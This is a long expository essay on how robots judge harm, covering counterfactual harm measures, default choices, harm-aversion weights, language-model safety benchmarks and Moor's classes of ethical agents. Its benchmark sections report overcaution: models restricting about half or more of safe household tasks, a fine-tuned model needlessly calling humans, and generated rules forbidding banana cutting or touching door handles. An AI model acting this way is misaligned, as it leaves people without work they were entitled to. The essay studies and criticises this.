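Under these conditions, any such objective can make a needlessly harmful action score best once circumstances change in a certain way. Retraining the agent on data from the new circumstances doesn't prevent this.

The two treatments suggest why. Suppose the designers penalise deaths after treatment 2, and the patient population then changes so that treatment 1, instead of treatment 2, kills people who would otherwise have survived. If both survival rates stay at 80%, the penalty steers the agent toward the more harmful treatment. Without a penalty, the agent is indifferent, so it may also choose the more harmful one. Because the survival data are the same before and after the change, an objective based on them can't adapt.

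The theorem proves that a harmful change exists but doesn't show that one is likely. If an agent maximises the person's own expected utility, it never picks an action when another has a higher expected utility, so its harm can be needless only when another action is exactly as good. At the hole, the two actions would tie if the chance of a fall after standing still dropped from 0.5 to 0.41. Standing still and stepping in would then both have an expected badness of 4.1, and the robot might step in and harm people for no overall gain. A rule to stand still in a tie would prevent this. That is consistent with the theorem, because the version that covers every objective requires two actions besides the default. Winfield's original scenario has four actions, so it meets this requirement.

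Exact ties are rare, so the more practical worry is a near tie in which a tiny gain brings a great deal of harm, as with the drug doses. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the objective. If engineers learned that treatment 1 had become the dangerous one, they could move the penalty, but they would need causal knowledge to learn this.

Harm-penalised utility avoids the problem for every positive λ, because an action with more harm and no more utility always scores lower. But to calculate it, an agent needs a correct causal model, one that also predicts what would have happened to people if the agent had acted differently.

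### Choosing the default

In the hole example, standing still is the default against which the robot compares its actions, so by definition it causes no harm. If the designers make stepping in the default instead, standing still has an expected harm of 2.95 and a benefit of 2.05 when the results are independent. The robot then steps in for every λ of 0 or more.

Richens and colleagues treat the choice of default as part of the question, just as a drug trial must specify what it compares the drug with, and they offer no general method for making that choice. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him, because nobody expected the gift. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so withholding them harms him. A doctor who neglects the standard treatment likewise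 harms her patient, whereas a bystander who doesn't treat a sick stranger only fails to benefit him.

A robot's default therefore depends on its job, and two identically built robots could need different defaults. A delivery robot passing the hole resembles the bystander, so standing still is a reasonable default. If a hospital bought a robot to stop patients from falling, its default would be to intervene.

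A bad default can hide harm. Suppose a robot is driving toward someone and its default is to keep going, which would knock her over. If it swerves and only clips her arm, the formula counts this as a benefit, although stopping would have left her unhurt. Richens and colleagues stress that they don't regard the default as harmless or morally best. But the measure compares the robot's actions only with the default, so an engineer could get a good safety record by choosing a dangerous one.

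Designers also have to decide which consequences to include when measuring harm. In one of Richens and colleagues' cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots a captive who is about to be tortured to death, and he dies painlessly. The causal structure is the same, but most people would say that the theft harmed Bob, and many would hesitate to say that the shot harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues therefore use two measures. The one they apply to the theft leaves out its effect on the other thief and gives a harm of $1, while the one they apply to the shot includes all its effects and gives no harm.

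In the hole example, leaving out the bump's effect on the fall would make every bump a harm of 4, even one that saves someone. That agrees with the view that a twisted ankle is a harm even when it leads to winning the match. But Richens and colleagues choose between their measures by asking which gives the intuitive answer. A robot has no intuitions to consult, so its designers would have to choose a measure in advance.

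### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an action harms someone if:

- she ends up below the default utility;
- the agent could have done something else, and doing this action rather than that one caused her to end up with this outcome rather than a better one.

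They also use a broader notion of cause. Ordinarily, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. When they consider what would have happened without the action, they can keep some other facts as they actually were. Under this definition, for example, a drone that bombs a refugee camp can count as harming the refugees even if rebels would otherwise have killed them all.

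In one example, an autonomous car on a motorway detects a stationary vehicle ahead, 8 seconds before it would hit it. The car's rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him.

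If the default action is to do nothing, the counterfactual measure gives no harm, because Bob would have been worse off had the car done nothing. On the rival definition, the answer depends on what else the car could have done. If the default utility is that of an uninjured driver and Bob could have swerved, the car harmed him by hitting the fence instead of alerting him. If he couldn't have swerved and the car had no better option, hitting the fence didn't harm him. The rival definition seems closer to what Bob and the manufacturer would argue about. The manufacturer could also argue that the default utility should be lower, since a driver heading for a collision can't expect to escape unhurt.

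Beckers and colleagues expect such disagreements and think it is an advantage that the definition makes them explicit. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may simply have different defaults in mind.

Beckers and colleagues measure harm by taking the lower of two utilities, that of the better outcome and the default, and subtracting the utility of the actual outcome. They use the largest such difference among the alternatives. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores him to full health, at 1, but has a 10% chance of killing him, at 0. If the default is full health, the medicine has a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so an agent that minimises harm would operate. If the patient has got used to his condition and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery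 has an expected harm of 0.05, so the agent would give the medicine.

This definition gives different figures for the two treatments. If the default outcome is a cure and the treatments' effects are independent, treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients. It counts as the cause of death even for patients the disease would have killed, because it killed them first. Treatment 1 leaves 20% to die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of these, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The other 4% would have died under every option.

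Richens and colleagues object to the 16%. They say that treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, and that a drug which fails where another would have worked is less effective, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues think it is worse to make doing nothing the default, because a doctor who never treated anyone would then cause no harm. They say that no treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2. That would be true if doctors only minimised harm, but a doctor who maximises U − λh would still give treatment 2 unless λ were above 3, since its benefit is four times its harm.

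The same disagreement arises at the hole. Suppose the default utility is that of an unhurt person, the results are independent, and the robot uses only the ordinary notion of cause. Stepping in then has an expected harm of 2.05, as before, but standing still now has one of 2.95, because the robot could have prevented most of the falls. With two actions and a default this high, the difference in expected harm always equals the difference in expected badness, here 0.9, so minimising either one favours stepping in. If people have to accept being bumped on a pavement, the default utility could be −4. Stepping in would then have an expected harm of 0.15, against 2.85 for standing still.

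The broader notion of cause also has odd results. In a case from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's choice counts as harming the soldier, which Richens and colleagues find clearly wrong.

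The definition is also hard to compute. The robot must consider every alternative action and many combinations of facts to hold fixed, and Beckers and colleagues show that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most real cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses. A robot's speed and direction also vary continuously, although designers could simplify the computation by giving the robot a short list of candidate movements and using the ordinary notion of cause.

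### Outcomes that nobody can observe together

A robot can't both stand still and step in with the same person at the same moment. Experiments can show how often people fall under each action, but not how many of those who fall after the robot steps in would otherwise have stayed unhurt. The same is true of the treatments. The 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that allergic patients are as robust as other patients. If only robust patients were allergic, the harm would be 0.2, and if no robust patients were allergic, it would be 0. The survival rates alone allow the same range for treatment 1, so doctors can prefer it only if they know how it works.

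The known probabilities do limit the expected harm of stepping in at the hole to between 1.8 and 2.3. It is 1.8 with complete overlap, and 2.3 if everyone who falls despite the robot would have been unhurt and everyone it leaves unhurt would have fallen. A robot with λ below about 0.39 always steps in, and one with λ above 0.5 stands still. The unobservable part affects the decision only between these values of λ. A cautious designer could assume the maximum harm of 2.3, which would keep a robot with λ = 0.45 still.

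A robot with a consequence engine could also estimate the pairs of outcomes, by simulating both actions with the same random draws and counting how often the person ends up worse off with the robot in her way. This is easy to program, but the designers decide which draws stay the same when the robot moves, and no experiment can fully check that decision.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions. It shows that someone who only watches the agent's behaviour can narrow down how much harm the model implies, but generally can't determine the exact amount. A safety authority that wanted to know what figure a robot was using would have to look inside it.

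### Can harm rankings go in a circle?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different problem in *Counterfactual Harm*. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis who has three options and six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Still latent (4), probability 5/6 |
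| Strong antibiotics | Extensively resistant infection (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant infection (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new option if it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm him. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so she switches to them. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3, so she switches again. But leaving patients untreated does better than weak antibiotics for at least 2/3 of them, so she switches back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that this notion of harm is inadequate for decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

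They trace the circle to the rule's counting how many patients do better or worse but not by how much, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The comparison also changes at each step, from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones.

Richens and colleagues' measure, by contrast, includes the size of each harm and keeps one default. With the ranks as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. If the default is no treatment and outcomes are independent, the expected harm is about 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. For any positive λ, the ranking from best to worst is no treatment, weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics. This ranking can't be circular, because each option has a single score.

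The circle can occur only if the doctor ignores the sizes of benefits and harms and also changes her default at every step. Suppose she still compares each new option with the one in use, but switches only if the benefit is more than 1 + λ times the harm. Benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility, so every switch raises expected utility, and no series of switches can lead back to the start. Nor does the circle affect a robot that maximises U − λh with standing still as its default.

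A changing default causes a different problem by keeping the agent stuck on its current option. In the tuberculosis case, whichever option is in use counts as harmless and the others count as somewhat harmful, so a harm-averse doctor never switches. A company would similarly be slow to improve its robots if it took each robot's current behaviour as the default for its next software update.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend judging options by expected utility, which can't rank them in a circle either. Changing the utilities of the six outcomes can reverse the ranking, as their own figures show. Strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst with utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, but the opposite is true with 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

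### Whether expected utility is enough

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that detecting harm does not require unobservable comparisons. They define "interventionist harm" by results that an experiment could measure. A treatment is harmful in this sense if, in some identifiable group, more people would die with it than without it.

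Sarvet and Stensrud are replying to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who hold that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning. In Mueller and Pearl's invented data, a treatment lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points, yet a counterfactual analysis shows that 21% of men would die if treated and survive if untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud find the same harm by separating the men who would have chosen the treatment from those who would not. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 70 points in the second. They prove that, for a choice between treatment and no treatment where each patient lives or dies, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data reveal any harm, provided that both use all the data.

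Doctors can also use their version to identify whom to treat. A robot could use the same approach if it could see whether people had noticed the hole. Suppose the robot could tell perfectly from people's gaze who would stop and who would fall, and the results of stepping in did not depend on which group a person was in. The robot would stand still for those who would stop and step in for those who would fall. It would harm nobody, and the average badness would fall from 4.1 to 2.05. This policy would be the best choice under expected badness and under every positive λ, so better sensors could make much of the dispute irrelevant.

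The proof concerns whether there is any harm, not how much weight harm should have. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the two approaches can recommend different actions once harm counts for more than benefit. Beckers and colleagues point out that following the average effect is the same as using the harm-averse rule with λ = 0. The disagreement is therefore about whether λ should be above 0.

In the hole example, there is a good argument for setting λ to 0, because the same person receives the harm and the benefit and doesn't know in advance which it will be. If the severities reflect the gambles she would accept, she would want the robot to step in, since 4.1 is less than 5.0. A robot that stands still because λ is 0.45 avoids injuring her itself but leaves her with the worse gamble. Richens and colleagues could answer that people also care about what causes the harm they suffer. She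 might prefer a fall through her own inattention to an injury from a machine, just as patients might prefer to risk dying of the disease rather than the treatment. If so, severities that describe only the injury leave out part of what she wants.

Harm aversion is easier to defend when one person suffers so that others benefit. In the earlier case, the robot could shove a bystander into the hole to save three people. If all three would otherwise certainly fall, the harm is 10 and the benefit is 30, so any λ above 2 protects the bystander. With four people, λ would have to be above 3. The required λ rises with the number of people saved, so no fixed λ protects him as fully as a prohibition does.

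## Robots that judge harm with language models

Every method described so far relies on a list of outcomes, forbidden acts or candidate movements that someone wrote in advance. A robot with a simulator for holes and collisions cannot detect that a guest is allergic to the nuts on its tray. To cover hazards that nobody listed, many developers now use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and images that can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language.

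### From a picture to a plan

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, divides the work between models. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks with people and plans the steps of a task. A vision-language-action model then turns images and words into motor commands. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that developers can connect the reasoning model to other controllers, such as a robot's navigation software. The report on the previous generation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes a further layer of low-level systems for physical safety, such as collision avoidance.

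In a robot of this kind, a decision about harm typically runs like this:

1. The camera image and the user's instruction go into the reasoning model, often with some written safety rules.
2. The model names hazards or judges a proposed action. The prompt in *EMBGuard* (2026), for example, supplies a picture of the scene and the action the robot plans to take, and asks whether the action is safe or unsafe.
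3. The model produces a plan, a question for the user or a refusal.
4. If there is a plan, the motor model carries it out, while the low-level controller deals with contact and collisions.

A language model might recognise that a person looking at her phone is about to walk into an open manhole, even if no programmer had thought of manholes. It might also suggest shouting a warning, which Winfield's consequence engine could evaluate only if someone had included it among the candidate actions.

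The drawback is that a vision-language model has no table listing the chance of a fall or the badness of a bump. In the worked case, anyone can see that the robot steps in because 4.1 is less than 5.0, and that it would stand still if the bump were graded 6. In a vision-language model, any equivalent information is spread across the network's parameters. Engineers can't look it up or correct it on its own, so they have to judge the model mainly by its answers.

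### The ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind's best-known test of such answers is the ASIMOV benchmark. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write most of the questions because researchers cannot stage thousands of accidents.

The questions with pictures began as frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene more hazardous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented a role for the robot and wrote instructions for it. In one example, a recycling robot with a curious child beside it is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish, and the question is whether that instruction is undesirable.

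Another set of questions comes from injury reports collected in about 100 American hospitals. A model rewrote the reports as scenes. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline is told not to use the guard. A third set contains dilemmas, some drawn from science fiction.

People then voted on the right answers. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, of which 1,140 have human labels, mostly for the generated pictures. "Alignment" is the share of yes-or-no answers that match these labels, so it measures agreement with the voters about what is desirable. Sermanet and colleagues point out that preferences differ between cultures and workplaces, and they leave a wide survey of these preferences to future work.

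The score also ignores severity, so a model loses as much for approving of leaving a floor wet as for approving of cutting someone's hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote many of the questions it answered, which might have given it an advantage. Any advantage was probably small, because OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on the injury questions, with 90.6% against Gemini's 89.7%.

### What a constitution adds

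A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place in the model's prompt before each question. The model then classifies an instruction as violating the constitution or not. People can write the rules, but Sermanet and colleagues generated most of theirs from the altered pictures. For instance, a picture with a chainsaw on a table led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

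A language model also amended the rules by repeatedly inventing a case in which a rule gave a bad result and rewriting the rule to cover that case. Asimov's First Law, read strictly, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This replaces a prohibition with an instruction to weigh outcomes, but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

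The paper's main result is a rise in alignment from 68.7% to 80.6% after one generated constitution of 32 rules went through five rounds of amendment. Each figure averages two conditions. In one, the model received an ordinary prompt. In the other, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. This condition shows how much guidance the rules themselves contain.

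| | Ordinary prompt | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 rules, as generated | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, the amended constitution was only 3.1 percentage points better than none, and the original rules were worse than none. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model without a constitution, which had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's three laws with an ordinary prompt from 85.1% to 81.5%. Amendment also lengthened the 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to nearly 34,000, which makes them harder for people to review.

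The model interprets each rule in light of the scene, unlike a hand-built action filter. In a live video test, it applied a rule against harming living things to a hand on a chopping board. But it also refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might make sense in a clinic but would be a nuisance almost anywhere else.

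In the same test, Sermanet and colleagues calculated a "violation score" from the probabilities that the model assigned to "True" and "False" as its answer. Cutting the hand scored 92%, and cutting a banana in another scene scored 0%. The score measures how confident the model is that an action breaks a rule. An action sure to cause a bruise and one sure to cause a death could both score 92%, so the score can't be used as a measure of an injury's probability or severity.

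### Severity, video and the newer robot models

ASIMOV-2.0, the next version, does include questions about severity. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, wrote 319 scenarios based on hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model has to predict the most likely injury, its severity, how the action would affect the risk, and how severe the most likely injury would be after the action. Five people answered the same questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios where the five answers differed too much.

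The leading models of September 2025, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, and judged whether it was highly severe with 88.7% accuracy. They did worse at judging the effects of an action, with top scores of 74% for its effect on the risk and 66% for the severity afterwards. The robot at the hole needs the last two judgements, because recognising that a fall would be bad doesn't settle whether to step in.

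Models also recognised risks less well in video than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, about the time a person takes to walk a metre.

Another test gave models a picture and a limit on what the robot could do, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to objects it could handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

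Gemini Robotics 2 came with another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls between itself and the motor model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. She calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and has it resume work once the area is clear.

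The developer produced these results on tests that it designed or chose. Stopping would also not help the person at the hole. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. *ARC* (2026) objects that testing a model doesn't certify a whole robot for a particular site. *ARC* is also promoting its own certification scheme, but the objection is sound because the same model could control a light toy or a heavy lifting arm.

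### Naming a hazard and handling it

Outside researchers have tested whether models that recognise a hazard also respond to it well. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, built 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, clinics and public places. Some tasks show a single image, and others show a sequence of images from a task in progress. The model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also choose to recover from a failure by itself or call a human.

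An answer gets full credit only if the model chooses the right type of response, identifies the risk correctly, and proposes a next action and any precautions that would work. The percentages below show the share of answers that passed each check and all the checks before it.

| Model and task | Right type of response | Risk also right | Handling also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single image | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
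| GPT-6 Astra, single image | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sequence | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Both models lost most of their points by choosing the wrong type of response. When they chose the right type, they usually identified the risk, at least in single images, but often failed to propose a workable way to handle it. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra failed at this last step in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right type of response and identified the risk. Because both measurements come from the same answers, this is fairly direct evidence that identifying a hazard and handling it are separate skills.

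Most of the wrong responses were too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 unnecessarily restricted 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out as asked. It went straight ahead with only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that needed a refusal, a question or precautions. A household robot that responded this way would rarely do anything reckless, but its owner might soon stop using it.

These tests used images from a video generator, and no robot moved. GPT-5 graded the explanations and plans, agreeing with human experts about 93% of the time. The wording of some tasks revealed the answer. Without the images, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3% of the single-image tasks completely right, compared with 50.3% with them.

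In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) described each household scene in text so that the models did not have to interpret images. They first asked nine models whether single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, were safe. They then asked for complete plans for 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with about twelve potential hazards each. A simulator carried out each plan and recorded any hazard the plan caused or left behind.

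Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on single actions, at 92.6%, but only about 51% of its plans were free of hazards, even when it was given safe examples and guidelines and reviewed its own plan. Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but have difficulty planning a long task safely.

Part of that drop comes from errors accumulating over many hazards. Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of unsafe single actions. If it avoided each of twelve hazards with that probability, independently, only 0.918¹², or about 36%, of its plans would be free of hazards. It did better than that. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2%, which would give about 91% safe plans, but its actual rate was 85%. The results show that even a small error rate per hazard is too high for a robot that meets a dozen hazards in each task. They don't clearly show that models also fail to act on hazards they can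 recognise. Some of the hazards were minor, such as leaving a cabinet open.

Having models review their plans reduced hazards but could make the plans less likely to achieve their goal. With GPT-5-mini, the share of safe plans rose from 61% to 70%, while the share that achieved the goal fell from 80% to 61%. Fewer plans were both safe and successful after review.

In *CAPSafe* the scene description mentions everything relevant, but a real robot has to look around. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 inspection tasks in which they had to explore simulated homes and report the hazards they saw. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that were correct with the share of hazards it found, was 34.7%, compared with 98.0% for a human inspector. Most errors were hazards that the models failed to report. A robot could therefore be too cautious about a hazard in plain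 view and still miss one in the next room.

### Would a model grade the same injury the same way twice?

In the worked case, raising a bump's grade from 4 to 6 reverses the robot's choice, so it matters whether a language model gives a bump the same grade each time, however someone describes it.

The clearest evidence on severity comes from Farag and colleagues, who had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, grade 41 kinds of household hazard from 1 to 10. The models ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical order. Three human judges agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, but the hazards in each pair came from different levels of severity, so many pairs should have been easy to judge. A ranking alone also isn't enough to decide the choice at the hole.

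Models did well at spotting the most severe hazards but missed more at the level just below, so their detection did not improve steadily with severity. The hazards at that second level included running a microwave with a sponge inside.

None of these studies tests whether the grade changes when the same injury is described in different words. Sermanet and colleagues' results give an indirect reason to worry that it does. Their model scored 83.6% when asked whether instructions were undesirable but 76.1% when asked whether they violated a one-line constitution called "You Decide", although neither question gave it much of a standard to apply.

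A designer could run a more direct test with the hole. She would describe the scene to the model many times, varying the stated chance of a fall if the robot stands still, and note the chance at which the model starts to recommend stepping in. If the model weighs outcomes by their probability, a switch at 41% implies that it treats a bump as 0.4 times as bad as a fall, and a switch at 59% implies 0.6. She could then replace "bumps into her" with "knocks against her" and repeat the test. If the switching point moved, the model would not be assigning a stable severity to a bump, and a robot that relied on it might make different choices in identical situations.

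### Training the movements themselves

Careful judgement by the reasoning model is of limited use if the motor model moves carelessly. Developers usually train motor models to complete tasks. Some now add a safety cost for events such as collisions, and look for the policy, or way of choosing movements, that solves this problem:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected total safety cost ≤ budget

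The budget limits the average cost per delivery. If the costs are the severities from the worked case and the budget is 0.05, a robot could bump someone once in 80 deliveries, or let someone fall once in 200, and stay within it. If only collisions have a cost, the policy will learn to stand still at the hole.

Later work uses SafeVLA for comparison more often than any other method. According to the survey *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), SafeVLA significantly reduced risky events in tests of handling objects and moving around, while maintaining task performance. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a matter of degree and that nothing enforces a limit once the robot is working. It therefore adds an explicit constraint layer, which works similarly to an action filter.

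*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises the usual training method, which subtracts a penalty for expected costs, because the robot often still breaks the limits or becomes too cautious. Its method learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot is in a region where it can stay safe. Inside that region, training rewards progress on the task, and near the edge it concentrates on getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks, this reduced total safety costs by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. Some of the apparent conflict between safety and success seems to come from the training method. But a vision-language model supplies the safety scores used in training, so the policy may never learn to avoid hazards that this model overlooks.

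Robots can also practise without risking real collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a video world model that predicts progress and collision risk, so the policy's safety depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Training on examples of good decisions, without stating how bad each outcome would be, can make over-caution worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 such examples. Its share of completely correct answers rose from 37.3% to 52.2% for single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% for sequences. In the sequences, it no longer went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone. However, it restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks, up from 47.4%, and called a human in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%.

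Jindal and colleagues got better results with a narrower skill, pointing only to objects that a robot could safely handle. They trained a model on 200 examples of this and then penalised it for pointing to any forbidden object. It broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with, and its general accuracy at pointing did not drop significantly.

### Whether the stated reason produced the action

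The training examples in that study included written reasoning, and Jindal and colleagues say the resulting text makes the model's safety reasoning transparent. In one of their examples, the picture shows a smoking, glowing rope, and the robot must not touch anything hot from friction. Before the extra training, the model wrote that it had to avoid the glowing section, then pointed to that section. It had misread the request as one to find the objects that broke the rule. The written reasoning made this mistake easy to find. The example also shows that a model can describe a hazard correctly and still give a dangerous answer.

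It is harder to show that a language model's reasoning produced its answer. Winfield's engine selects an action using the same score that explains the choice. A language model writes a reason and then an answer, and the answer may depend on features of the picture that the written reason leaves out. Jindal and colleagues found that models generally broke fewer limits when given more computation for "thinking", although the GPT models did not improve steadily. This comparison shows that extra computation generally helps, but not that the particular reasons affect the answer.

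Researchers could check whether a model relies on its written reasons by altering them and keeping the picture the same. If they changed the text to describe a cold metal clip as hot, a model that relied on the text should stop pointing to the clip. If it still pointed to the clip, the text would be a poor guide to how it chose.

In a robot with separate reasoning and motor models, the movement can also differ from the decision. The reasoning model may output an instruction to step gently into someone's path, and the motor model may turn it into a shove. If the shove injures the person, an investigator would need records from both models and from the collision controller to find out why, because the reasoning model's explanation covers only the decision.

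## Whether any of this is ethical reasoning

An investigator with complete records from every part of a robot would still have to decide whether the process that led to its movement counts as ethical reasoning. For Winfield's engine, the records would show a few numbers and a comparison between them. Some philosophers think a process like this can be a simple kind of ethical reasoning, while others think no machine can reason ethically, however good its choices are.

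### Moor's four classes

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), divides machines and people into four classes:

- Ethical impact agents help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the customer's balance before paying out.
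- Explicit ethical agents can pick out ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it.
- Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

Every robot that could bump someone is an ethical impact agent. A robot that minimises the probability of harm is also an implicit ethical agent, because its designers decided which events to count and it responds to them automatically. So is a robot with a filter that keeps it half a metre from people. The filter resembles another of Moor's examples, the collision warning in a plane.

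Some robots that only follow rules may belong in Moor's higher class of explicit agents. He places Asimov's fictional robots there because they consult three general laws before acting. By that standard, the program by Dennis and colleagues, which ranks principles and picks the least serious breach, is a stronger candidate for the class than the distance filter.

Winfield considers his consequence engine an explicit agent, but Moor's wording leaves room for doubt. In 2009, Moor still called a sophisticated explicit robot "futuristic", and Winfield's e-puck dealt with a single kind of danger, not a variety of situations. An earlier version of the article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), also counts as explicit a machine that only acts as if it had general principles, and says the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of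 degree.

The worked case supports this last point. If designers give every harm a severity of 1, the expected badness of an action equals the probability of harm. The probability minimiser is therefore a robot that minimises expected badness with a bump and a fall graded as equally severe. If one robot is an implicit agent and the other an explicit one, that distinction depends on a single number in a table.

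In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) rejects this way of classifying machines, arguing that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all.

### Winfield's verdict on his own robot

Winfield wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he said he had completely changed his mind, and credited his collaborator Michael Fisher with persuading him. He now thought engineers could build a "minimally ethical" robot. After the e-puck experiments, he still didn't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. He told a reader of his blog that the robot was pathological in a sense, because it has "no choice but to behave the way it is programmed to".

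By 2015, he was arguing on Robohub that the robot is an explicit ethical agent because it simulates its possible actions, evaluates their consequences and uses rules to choose between them. But he also called it an "ethical zombie", since it has to follow the harm-minimising rules in its program and can't justify its decisions afterwards.

Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom he quotes in the same article, expects any plausible moral theory to give some weight to consequences, even if it also gives weight to other things. A robot that takes consequences into account is therefore considering something that matters morally. She points out that Winfield can say this without making the "much stronger claim" that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. In the hole case, the robot takes the bump and the fall into account but not the person's lack of consent, which is an obvious objection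 to stepping in, though stepping in may still be right.

Winfield treats the ability to justify one's choices as the mark of a full ethical agent. Moor expects explicit ethical agents to offer justifications too, and thinks asking for them is the best way to judge a robot's competence. Comparing the robot's decisions with people's would be less convincing, because people disagree so much about ethics. The e-puck would do badly on this test. Engineers could program it to report that it turned right because 4 is less than 10, but it couldn't explain why a bump should count as 4.

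### The argument from feeling

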